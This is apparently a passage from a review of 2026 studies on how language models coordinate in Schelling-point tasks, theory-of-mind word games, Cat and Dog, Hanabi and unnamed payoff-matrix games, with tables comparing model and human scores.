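Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. Each experiment had 14 questions, answered by about 50 people. Each question came with a short list of options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Every model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. The main analysis used seven models whose full reasoning can be inspected: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

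Aharon and colleagues multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 on average and, with five options, perfect agreement scores 5. The scores below are averages over the 14 questions from each city. Each model score combines the answers of models from one family.

| Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
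| Llama, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models have their largest lead over people under "pick", but the lead is least meaningful there because nobody was trying to match. A person who chose Wednesday evening because they liked Wednesdays did nothing wrong. When told to coordinate, people raised their scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's scores rose by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities. When Aharon and colleagues combined all seven models, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse in Nottingham when guessing or coordinating.

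It is hard to tell level-k from team reasoning in models using the "guess" results. Models had to guess what another LLM would choose, but the prompt didn't specify whether the other LLM was also guessing, trying to match or just picking. Llama's answers were more varied under "guess" than under "pick", which none of the three explanations would predict.

One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People's scores rose from 1.46 under "pick" to 4.33 under "coordinate", because nearly everyone who was trying to match chose money. The models did no better when told they had a partner. They scored 2.80 under "pick" and 2.71 under "coordinate", where they most often chose chocolate.

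Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Under "guess", most people chose 2000, which stands out as the start of a new millennium. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. This has the form of team reasoning, since the model looks for a property that only one option has. But every option on such a list is unique in some way, so the players must also expect each other to notice the same property. Most people would not know that 1979 is prime, but other models might, so choosing it makes more sense for a model that expects to play with another model.

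### Where the models did well

Simple changes to the prompt raised the models' scores. In the most successful, which Aharon and colleagues called "culture", they told models to choose as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham would. Under the "coordinate" instruction, they also told the models that their partner was a human from the same city. Qwen's "coordinate" score in Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80, and Llama's in Nottingham from 2.50 to 2.66. With the culture prompt, both families scored higher than people in both cities under all three instructions. On the question about days of the week, nearly all the models chose Saturday night, as people did.

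This shows that the models had the relevant knowledge about people and could use it when prompted. It is weaker evidence that they were reasoning about a partner, because their scores under "pick" rose too. Qwen's score in Amsterdam went from 1.77 to 2.98 under "pick", a bigger gain than under "coordinate". On the Saturday night question, the models scored 4.67 when picking and 4.74 when coordinating. The prompt seems to have given the models a common habit, which raised their scores whether or not they had a partner.

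A different prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the models had tended to choose whichever came first. With the new prompt, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and their score under "coordinate" reached 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so although models matched other models about as well as people matched other people, a model and a person would often have failed to match.

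Aharon and colleagues also measured this problem directly by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the "coordinate" prompt, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The "culture" prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. So a high score among models is a poor guide to whether they can anticipate people.

The models did better in the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players divide discs of different values on a nine-by-nine board. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value. With *k* discs, there are 2ᵏ equilibria, one for each division the players could agree on. Both players want to agree, but each also wants more of the discs.

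Aharon and colleagues compared models' choices with those that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Two students earned a combined average of 51.5 points, whereas a model and a student earned about 61. Students averaged 18.8 points when matched with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 when matched with GPT-oss-120B, while the models earned about 28.5 in both cases. The larger model was evidently better at avoiding disputes with people. But a program that gave each disc to the nearest player did as well or better, with combined earnings of 66 to 76 points, so a player can do well in this game without predicting the other player in detail. The experiment had no "pick" version for comparison.

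### More reasoning did not produce more matches

Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Scores did not clearly improve at the higher settings, and sometimes fell. The amount of reasoning also made little difference to total earnings in the Bargaining Table. If the models were matching by reasoning about each other, one might expect more reasoning to help.

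Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long, elaborate rationale in its traces and then chose the first option on the list. Models often justified this choice by saying that another LLM would probably do the same. The researchers consider the rule arbitrary because they had shuffled the options. But the prompt did not mention shuffling, so the models had no way to know that their partner might see a different order. Choosing the first option is a good rule for matching if both players see the same list in the same order. These traces are evidence of bad luck or a careless assumption about the partner's list, but not necessarily of a failure to understand the game.

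GPT-oss-120B could also reason about its partner in some detail and still fail to match them. With the "culture" prompt and the high reasoning setting, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Both choices were attempts to predict what a person from Nottingham would choose, and the reasoning was more specific than anything in the trace Ihle quoted. Aharon and colleagues count them as overthinking, because most people chose the more obvious year. Whether a model matches its partner therefore doesn't prove whether it reasoned about that partner.

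An informal test of older models suggests something similar. *Research update*, by tbaylabs, found that written reasoning began to help Llama models coordinate at about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better than the control condition only at about 405 billion. Some models also reasoned in the version of the task that was supposed to exclude it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

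Ballestero and colleagues compared changes in the models' reasoning with changes in their choices. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the traces by main strategy without telling it which instruction had prompted each trace. Under "pick", the models in most traces mentioned no strategy or simply chose an answer that stood out. Under "coordinate", they mostly discussed what others would find obvious or looked for a uniquely prominent answer. The share of traces with such strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement between copies of the same model rose by only 14 points.

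Part of the gap is unavoidable, because copies already agreed 58 per cent of the time and agreement could not have risen by more than 42 points. A model may also think carefully about its partner and settle on the answer it would have given anyway. The game that rewarded different answers left more room for improvement, but strategic reasoning rose by 68 points while agreement fell by only 31. Counting the traces that mention the other player would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the game changed the models' choices.

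Information about the partner had a similar effect. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy or a person, the traces changed to mention the new partner, but agreement changed by no more than 2 percentage points in either game. This small change is reasonable if the best answer is the same for every partner, as it may be when the aim is to match. It is harder to justify when two copies are trying to differ, because a model that knows it is playing with its own copy has a strong reason to choose at random.

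The most recent results are less favourable to the models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied whether separately developed agents could coordinate the first time they met, using very simple environments that each isolated one difficulty. Even leading models struggled. Hayler and colleagues attribute this largely to a limited understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes. The models also made poor use of the meanings of words, which in principle give them an extra way to coordinate. Questions about cities and numbers may have made the models look more capable, because many have a famous answer that a model can reach by habit.

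## What traces say about the other player's knowledge and conventions

All five models in Ihle's experiment had the same instructions, so a trace could describe the game correctly, as the argument's first premise requires, without mentioning what any other player knew. The premise is harder to satisfy in a game where the players know different things, or where a move works only if the partner interprets it as intended. A correct description of such a game has to include facts about the partner, which a reader can check against what the experimenters told each player.

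Two groups of researchers published experiments with such games in 2026. Both asked the models to write out their reasoning, so most of the text they studied is elicited rationale rather than reasoning traces in the strict sense.

### A tailor and a surgeon choose a word

Psychologists often test theory of mind with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts an object away, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. The training data of language models probably includes many versions of this story, so a correct answer may come from memory. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a coordination game, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task.

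Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They can't communicate, and they win if they choose the same word. One word relates to the first player's profession, another to the second player's, a third loosely to both, and the last to neither. In the main example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

As in Ihle's game, the payoffs don't favor any one answer. The best choice depends on who knows whose profession, which differs between the three versions of the game.

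| Version | Does the tailor know the partner's profession? | Does the surgeon? | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Yes | Yes | Stitches |
| Asymmetric | Yes | No | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | No | No | Bicycle |

In the symmetric version, the surgeon could give any argument for "scalpel" that the tailor could give for "fabric", so neither word is a safe choice. "Stitches" is the only word that suits both professions, and both players can see this.

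In the asymmetric version, the surgeon doesn't know who the partner is but knows that the partner knows the surgeon's profession. To the surgeon, "stitches" is just another medical word, less typical than "scalpel". The surgeon's profession is the only one both players know, so "scalpel" is the obvious choice. The tailor can work this out from what the surgeon doesn't know, and should also answer "scalpel" rather than "fabric" or "stitches".

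In the zero-knowledge version, neither the tailor nor the surgeon can expect a stranger to think of their profession. "Bicycle" stands out to both because it has nothing to do with the other three words. This is the least certain of the three answers, because a player who studied the list closely might notice that "stitches" is also unique in going with both "fabric" and "scalpel".

Two players who always chose the word closest to their own profession would answer "fabric" and "scalpel" in every version and never match. If both instead chose the word with the most links to the other words, they would answer "stitches" every time and always match, without considering what anyone knew. Rocca and colleagues therefore reported matches on the expected word separately and treated other matches as accidental. Two players choosing at random would match in 25 per cent of games, but on the expected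 word in only about 6 per cent (1/4 × 1/4).

The asymmetric version mainly tests the tailor, who has to set aside their own profession to answer "scalpel". A surgeon will give that answer even if they think only about surgery.

### What the models chose

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions. Each model played all three versions of the game with every pair, under three prompts. One prompt asked only for the word, another asked the model to think step by step, and a third told it to think about what each player knew about the other. That made 90 games per model and 1,260 in total.

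Gemini 3.1 Pro did by far the best, choosing the expected word in nearly 100 per cent of the symmetric and asymmetric games, whichever prompt it received. Most of the other models matched on the expected word in fewer than half of the symmetric games and only about 20 to 30 per cent of the asymmetric ones. The asymmetric games usually went wrong because the player in the tailor's position chose its own word or the shared one.

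The zero-knowledge version was the hardest. With the prompt about what each player knew, most models matched in 10 to 30 per cent of games. With the other two prompts, nearly all models almost never matched, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly. Usually at least one player chose the word for its own profession, although it had been told that its partner didn't know that profession.

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models needs careful interpretation. Twelve of the 14 models were open models with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, and another was a lightweight version of Gemini, so the poor results mostly come from small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the ten scenarios, so it had come up with the associations between words and professions itself. Some of the shared words are puns, such as "server" for a chef and a software engineer, and "school" for a marine biologist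 and a mathematics teacher.

### What the models wrote

Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro code each rationale by the highest of four levels it reached. They gave the model ten hand-coded examples, but had not yet formally checked its coding against human coders'.

| Level | What the rationale discusses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow inference | Only the words, or some other simple rule | "Stitches" fits both tailoring and surgery |
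| Behavioural inference | The partner's behaviour, but not what they know or think | We both have an eye for detail, so "fabric" is safe |
| Other-directed theory of mind | What the partner knows or thinks | They don't know my profession, so they will look for a neutral word |
| Recursive theory of mind | What the partner thinks about the player's own mind | The pianist knows that I know their profession, so "crescendo" is the obvious choice |

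Reasoning at a high level can still be wrong, so the judge also recorded whether any reasoning about the partner's mind was consistent with the prompt. In one symmetric game, a tailor expected the surgeon to avoid the obvious medical words because the tailor would be expecting them. It chose "fabric", reasoning that surgeons work with tissues, which are a kind of fabric. This reached the highest level, but nothing in the prompt suggested that the surgeon would avoid obvious words. In an asymmetric game, another tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, although the prompt had just stated the opposite.

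Another tailor in the asymmetric version gave the expected answer, "scalpel", but for a poor reason. It wrote that the word might appeal to both professions because both value precision. Checking only the answer, or only whether the trace mentions the partner, would miss this flaw in the reasoning.

When the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking, most models reasoned about the partner's mind in the asymmetric and zero-knowledge games. They often managed without such reasoning in the symmetric game, where linking the words to both professions was enough. When asked explicitly to reason about the partner's mind, the weaker models often did so but contradicted the prompt. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, the largest open model, consistently avoided such contradictions. Asking for any kind of reasoning tended to reduce accidental matches, but only the best models made up for the loss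 by matching more often on the expected word.

For the games that ended without a match, Rocca and colleagues sorted the mistakes into three groups.

| Group | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Identity and meaning | Inventing a profession for either player, making far-fetched links between words and professions, or misjudging how strong a link is |
| Tracking knowledge | Misstating what either player knows, misstating what they know about each other's knowledge, or ignoring information in the prompt |
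| Strategy | Inventing goals such as being original, or treating the word for one's own profession as obvious to everyone |

In the asymmetric games, models most often made mistakes about what their partner knew, and rarely about what they knew themselves. In the zero-knowledge games, they most often treated their own word as obvious to everyone, and often also misstated what their partner knew. In the symmetric games, most failures came from unexpected word associations or invented goals. These are errors in the first premise of the reasoning, and a reader can find them by comparing the rationale with the prompt.

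### Correct rationales in games without a match

Rocca and colleagues found that in many failed games, the rationales described both players' knowledge correctly. They take this as a sign that models struggle to turn correct inferences into good choices. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, these models would have literal theory of mind but lack functional theory of mind.

The partner's choice may also explain why some games failed despite a correct rationale. A match requires two good choices, and the partner was another copy of the same model, with a different profession and sometimes different information. Suppose the tailor describes the situation perfectly and answers "scalpel", but the surgeon answers "stitches". The tailor's rationale then counts as a correct one from a failed game, although the tailor did nothing wrong. To show that a player failed to use its own inference, researchers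 would have to find correct rationales followed by the wrong word from the same player. The overall finding doesn't separate those cases from failures caused by the partner's choice.

Rocca and colleagues call the work a pilot study. Each model played only ten games for each combination of version and prompt, and two of the ten scenarios are nearly identical, with a tailor and a surgeon in both. No humans played, so nobody knows how often people would choose the expected words. Because models played only with copies of themselves, the results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would do as well with a partner that had different associations.

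### Cat and Dog

To choose well, a player may need to know both what a partner knows and how the partner will interpret a signal. Hayler and colleagues studied this problem with Cat and Dog, a game that Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021).

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can end the game at once, remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or signal to Bob by turning on a light on his side or leaving it off. Bob can then guess the animal or decline to guess. The players share every gain and loss.

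| What happens | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 5 (−5 for the wall, +10 for the guess) |
| Alice signals and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice signals and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice signals and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

Two conventions would earn the maximum every time if both players used the same one. The light could mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse, and the rules don't favour either convention.

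Let *p* be the probability that Bob interprets Alice's signal correctly. If Bob guesses, signalling earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This is more than the safe 5 only if *p* is above 0.75, so signalling makes sense only if Alice believes that more than three-quarters of possible partners share her convention. If she has no idea which convention Bob uses, *p* is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average. Bob's decision is different because the wall is still there and declining to guess earns only 0.5, so he should guess if he is more than 52.5 per cent sure of the animal. With no convention to rely on, he should decline to guess, and Alice should have removed the wall.

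Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, because the players have never met and can't agree on anything before the game. Systems that learn by playing with copies of themselves, such as the specialised Hanabi program, often do badly at it because they develop private conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* describes a training method that avoids such conventions, and the resulting agents still scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi when playing with copies of themselves. A player can therefore do very well in Hanabi without private conventions.

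Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be playing with other models and should choose strategies that would score well in such pairings. The models also had the full rules and payoffs, so they had all the information they needed to see that removing the wall was the best choice.

### Two models and two "natural" conventions

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", which made signalling risky. It then suggested that an action such as turning on the light usually corresponds to the first option, which was the cat. It described removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 as "very safe", but a possible 10 as much better. It wrote that it could not be sure, but signalled anyway.

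GPT-5.2 saw the light and decided that the "natural convention" was that it meant a dog, because turning on a light is like giving a warning. It did not consider declining to guess. With these two conventions, Bob misinterprets the signal whichever animal Alice sees, and the players lose 10 points.

Gemini's rationale is largely accurate about the game, including the arbitrary choice of convention and the value of the safe option. But it doesn't estimate how likely Bob is to interpret the signal correctly, and it compares a possible gain of 10 with the safe 5 without mentioning the possible loss of 10. GPT-5.2's rationale relies on a shared convention that the players didn't have. A reader checking the first premise would therefore find fault only with GPT-5.2's rationale, even though Gemini made the mistake that put the pair at risk.

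Hayler and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a small version of Hanabi with only one life. GPT-5.2 held two 1s. Gemini had pointed to the older one in an earlier hint, but that card was useless because a matching card had already been played. The newer one was playable. Gemini gave another hint about 1s, reasoning correctly that GPT-5.2 would now know that the new card was a 1. But Gemini misjudged what GPT-5.2 would conclude from the hint. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a helpful partner would hint only at playable cards, so it played the older card and lost the game.

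In Hanabi, Riemer and colleagues would measure literal theory of mind by a player's beliefs about its own cards, and functional theory of mind by the points the team loses. By that standard, GPT-5.2's literal theory of mind failed first, because it had a false belief about its cards and then made a move that was reasonable given that belief.

### How the models played over many games

A single game may be unrepresentative, so Hayler and colleagues gave the models each situation in Cat and Dog 100 times. As Alice, several models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did this, but as Bob it guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. As Alice, it therefore failed to follow the convention it relied on as Bob. If it played with a copy of itself, it would guess correctly only when the animal was a cat. GPT-5.2 did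 better and removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played almost perfectly, though both are much weaker than GPT-5.2 at mathematics and programming. As Alice they removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only a signal. When Hayler and colleagues disabled the models' reasoning, both played much worse, so writing something out did matter. They also found that the models' traces closely matched the rationales the models gave on request, and concluded that the reasoning was faithful. But a model's trace and its rationale can agree and both leave out whatever decided the move.

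Small changes that did not affect the payoffs had large effects on behavior. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. This is sensible if they had interpreted "on" as having an obvious meaning that "red" lacks. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall less often, and Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point. Translating the whole description into German strengthened this tendency. Translation doesn't make 1 point better than 5, so Qwen3-14B's earlier success evidently depended partly on the wording.

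In another version, the prompt told each model that it was playing with an identical copy of itself. A model that finds it natural for the light to mean "cat" has good reason to expect its copy to agree, which makes signalling more attractive. GPT-5.2 did shift towards signalling, and removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. But it turned on the light for both animals, so its copy learned nothing from the signal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo also removed the wall less often, in about half the games where they saw a dog, and scores fell. The models responded to the information about their partner but did not work out what their copy would need to see.

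Hayler and colleagues suggest two possible causes for these failures. A model might reason poorly about how its partner will interpret a signal, or it might fail to recognize that the players have no shared convention. The experiments don't separate these causes, and the researchers think both contribute. They also observed that models strongly tended to avoid giving up the 5 points for removing the wall, which may have encouraged the models to treat some convention as natural.

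### Newer models and a written rule

More recent models gave mixed results. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall as Alice at different reasoning settings.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, and Claude Opus 5 went from never choosing the best move to choosing it about three-quarters of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the older GPT-5.2 at every setting. GPT-5 mini's average score fell with more reasoning, from 3.23 at the low setting to 0.86 at the high one. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, small models were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. A longer rationale may therefore contain more false statements about the partner.

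Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the newer models. As Alice, it scored exactly 5, the score a player earns by removing the wall, with each of four partners, including a copy of itself. Each pairing played only five games, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro also led the language models in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test in which teams had to survive, build and fight in a simulated world. At the hardest setting, it earned 17.5 per cent of the available rewards for coordination and GPT-5.4 earned only 4.2 per cent, although their scores for ordinary tasks were close (13.8 and 11.8 per cent), so doing well at ordinary tasks does not guarantee doing well at coordination.

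Hayler and colleagues also added a short set of principles to the prompt, instructing models to avoid any signal that they could replace with a different but equivalent one. Every pair tested in Cat and Dog then scored 5 in every game. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were much less effective. The models could evidently recognise an arbitrary convention when instructed to look for one, as Gemini 3 Pro had done without instruction. But without the principles, many of them failed to treat a convention's arbitrariness as a reason not to use it.

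The instruction does not appear to have given the models an understanding of the problem, because they also followed it in a game where its purpose no longer applied. In a version with ten rounds, players can learn from the first results what a signal means and use it from then on. Without the instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 when playing with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, so both models could establish a convention when the game allowed it. With the instruction, both scored 50 because they took the safe 5 in every round.

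### Games in which reasoning about the partner helped

The models did much better at another of Hayler and colleagues' games, Hint-Guess. Each player has a hand of cards marked with a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and has to indicate it by showing a card from their own hand.

To understand some hints, the guesser has to consider what else the hinter could have shown. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2C, and the hinter holds 1B and 3A. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show 1B. A hint of 3A has nothing in common with either of the guesser's cards, but the guesser can infer that the target is 2C. In a test with four models and four types of hint, including this one, the players succeeded in all but 4 of 192 games. They also nearly always chose the hints that people would choose. This is good evidence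 that models can interpret a move by considering the partner's alternatives, at least when the cards suggest an answer and the players don't have to invent a convention.

Some failures came from overly elaborate reasoning. In another game, the hinter had a card identical to the target and showed it. GPT-5.4 worked out a code that could distinguish four of the five possible targets, concluded that the matching card must stand for something else, and guessed wrong.

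Earlier research had found that asking a model to predict its partner's move could improve coordination. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested models of the GPT-4 generation, which are now mainly of historical interest. In their version of Battle of the Sexes, each player had a favourite option. If both players chose the same option, the one who favoured it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. If they chose differently, neither earned anything. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the options, as people often do to keep things fair. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the players matched in only five rounds.

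Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern by asking it to predict the program's next move. Its predictions followed the pattern correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only watched the game as an outsider. GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't act on those predictions when it chose its own.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they called social chain-of-thought. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes this as using two prompts per round, one for the prediction and one for the best move given that prediction. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, and the players matched in eight of ten rounds. With the roles reversed, however, GPT-4 matched the program in only three rounds, compared with five without the prediction.

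The method also helped in games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted their move first. In Battle of the Sexes, participants who played with the predicting version matched its choice more often, earned more points, and were more likely to think they had been playing with a person. The written prediction affected the play here, which supports the view that such text can influence a model's choices.

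A later experiment makes the benefit harder to interpret. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to check. Unlike in a coordination game, the players' interests conflict. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices. In one condition, they had to predict the employer's move first, and the prediction determined the best reply.

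| Model | Average payoff without prediction | Average payoff with prediction | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

All three models earned much more when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted well. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than coin flips. Sohail and colleagues also found that players who changed their moves more often tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive and harder for the program to exploit. A model that does better after writing a prediction has not necessarily understood its opponent.

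Hanabi offers broader evidence that models' statements about a partner are related to success. In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play in teams of five. After each hint, the giver explained its purpose and predicted how the recipient would interpret it, and the recipient wrote its own interpretation. Another model judged how well these statements agreed. Teams whose recipients interpreted the purpose of hints more accurately tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 14 models. For the givers' predictions of the recipient's interpretation, the correlation with score was 0.58.

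These correlations are strong, but a generally more capable model would probably both explain itself better and play better, even if neither ability depended on the other. There were also clear exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.7 out of 100 for interpreting hints it received, but its teams averaged only 7.2 points in the game. Qwen3-30B scored lower for interpreting hints, at 72.6, yet its teams averaged 19.6 points.

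## Recognising a named game and solving an unfamiliar one

Ihle's prompt called the task a coordination game, and Claude's trace for "An island" added the term "schelling point". This addition is the best evidence in the trace for the argument's second premise, that the description goes beyond repeating the prompt. It shows that Claude connected the prompt with a known type of game, but a model can do this without working out what to do in the particular game it is given.

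In most texts, the story of two suspects in separate cells is followed by the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and the conclusion that both will betray each other. A model that has learned this association can give the name and the conclusion without comparing any payoffs.

Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays two players 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If the 5 drops to 2, cooperating becomes the best response to a cooperator, while defecting is still the best response to a defector. This is now a coordination game, but the story and labels haven't changed, so someone who goes by the name will still defect. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) note in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that Georgousis and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 2026, when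 models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in the payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

Recognising the type of game is still useful because it lets a player rule out many bad strategies. For example, a player should be as predictable as possible in Ihle's game, but being predictable loses at Rock, Paper, Scissors. Recognising the type also takes some skill, because the same type of game can appear as a story, a table of numbers or a list of rules.

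### Payoff tables without names

Researchers can test whether a model does more than recognise a game by removing the game's name and story. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that handled textbook games perfectly. They gave it tables of random payoffs for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and asked it for a mixed strategy for each player, meaning the probability of choosing each action.

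They scored the answers by exploitability, the total amount that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. If *A* is the table of the row player's payoffs and *p* and *q* are the two mixed strategies, then

exploitability = maxᵢ (*Aq*)ᵢ − minⱼ (*p*ᵀ*A*)ⱼ.

Here maxᵢ (*Aq*)ᵢ is the most the row player could earn against *q*, and minⱼ (*p*ᵀ*A*)ⱼ is the least the row player could earn by playing *p*. The difference is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

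*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on a textbook about randomised algorithms, includes a small game that illustrates this. Each number is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 6 |
| Down | 7 | 4 |

Suppose both players choose each action half the time. The row player earns 5.5 from either Up or Down, while the column player concedes 6 by playing Left and only 5 by playing Right, so the exploitability is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. The row player can do better by changing the probability *p* of choosing Up. The column player then concedes 7 − 2*p* with Left and 4 + 2*p* with Right, and both equal 5.5 when *p* is 3/4. If the row player uses this probability and the column player keeps the even mixture, the exploitability is zero. The xAI model Grok reached this solution in writing.

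Nie and colleagues divided exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and accepted any answer below 0.10. In the game above, an answer in which both players mix evenly scores 0.5/6, or about 0.08, and passes. The model also had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
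| Original model with three worked examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | Not tested |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solutions to small games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on exploitability scores for small games | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

Despite the generous scoring, the original model solved only about a third of the smallest games. A program that always picked the single action with the best worst case solved more than twice as many. Worked examples made the model perform worse, and Nie and colleagues suspect that it imitated the look of the examples instead of their method.

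Nie and colleagues trained copies of the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 games, showing some copies the solutions and others only exploitability scores. Both kinds improved on larger games they had never seen, although results varied widely between the copies trained on scores. On the first attempt, the copies trained on solutions solved 33 per cent of the 5×5 games, while the original model solved none.

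The copies also learned to ignore useless actions. When Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables, adding only actions that a player could rule out step by step, the copies solved 95 per cent of these games. They solved only about 1 per cent of ordinary 12×12 games. A memorised list of games could not produce this pattern, so the copies had probably learned an approximate method that worked for small problems.

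These results don't show that language models in general can only recall textbook games. Nearly all the results come from one small model, which had to output two lists of probabilities in a strict format without reasoning at length. The drop in performance from textbook to anonymous games may also exaggerate the effect of removing the name, since many textbook games have a one-word answer.

Formatting alone can determine a model's score. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved almost nothing in the same test, but only 8 per cent of its answers were in a readable format, and Nie and colleagues drew no conclusion about its reasoning. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an auction experiment in which formatting failures raised scores instead. The software replaced every unreadable answer with half of the item's value to the bidder, which is also the equilibrium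 bid. Nearly 89 per cent of Kimi K2's answers were unreadable, and each was counted as perfect play.

### Leading models in newly generated games

Leading models do far better in unfamiliar games when they can reason before each move. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates new two-player card games with betting. In one of them, each player receives three cards from a deck of eight. A pair of jacks adds 3 points to a hand, each king subtracts 3, and players can risk a chip to look at one of the opponent's cards. If either player has a pair, both then choose between Press, Hold and Bluff. Twelve models played 50 of the generated games in more than 40,000 matches, given only the rulebook and the events of the current deal.

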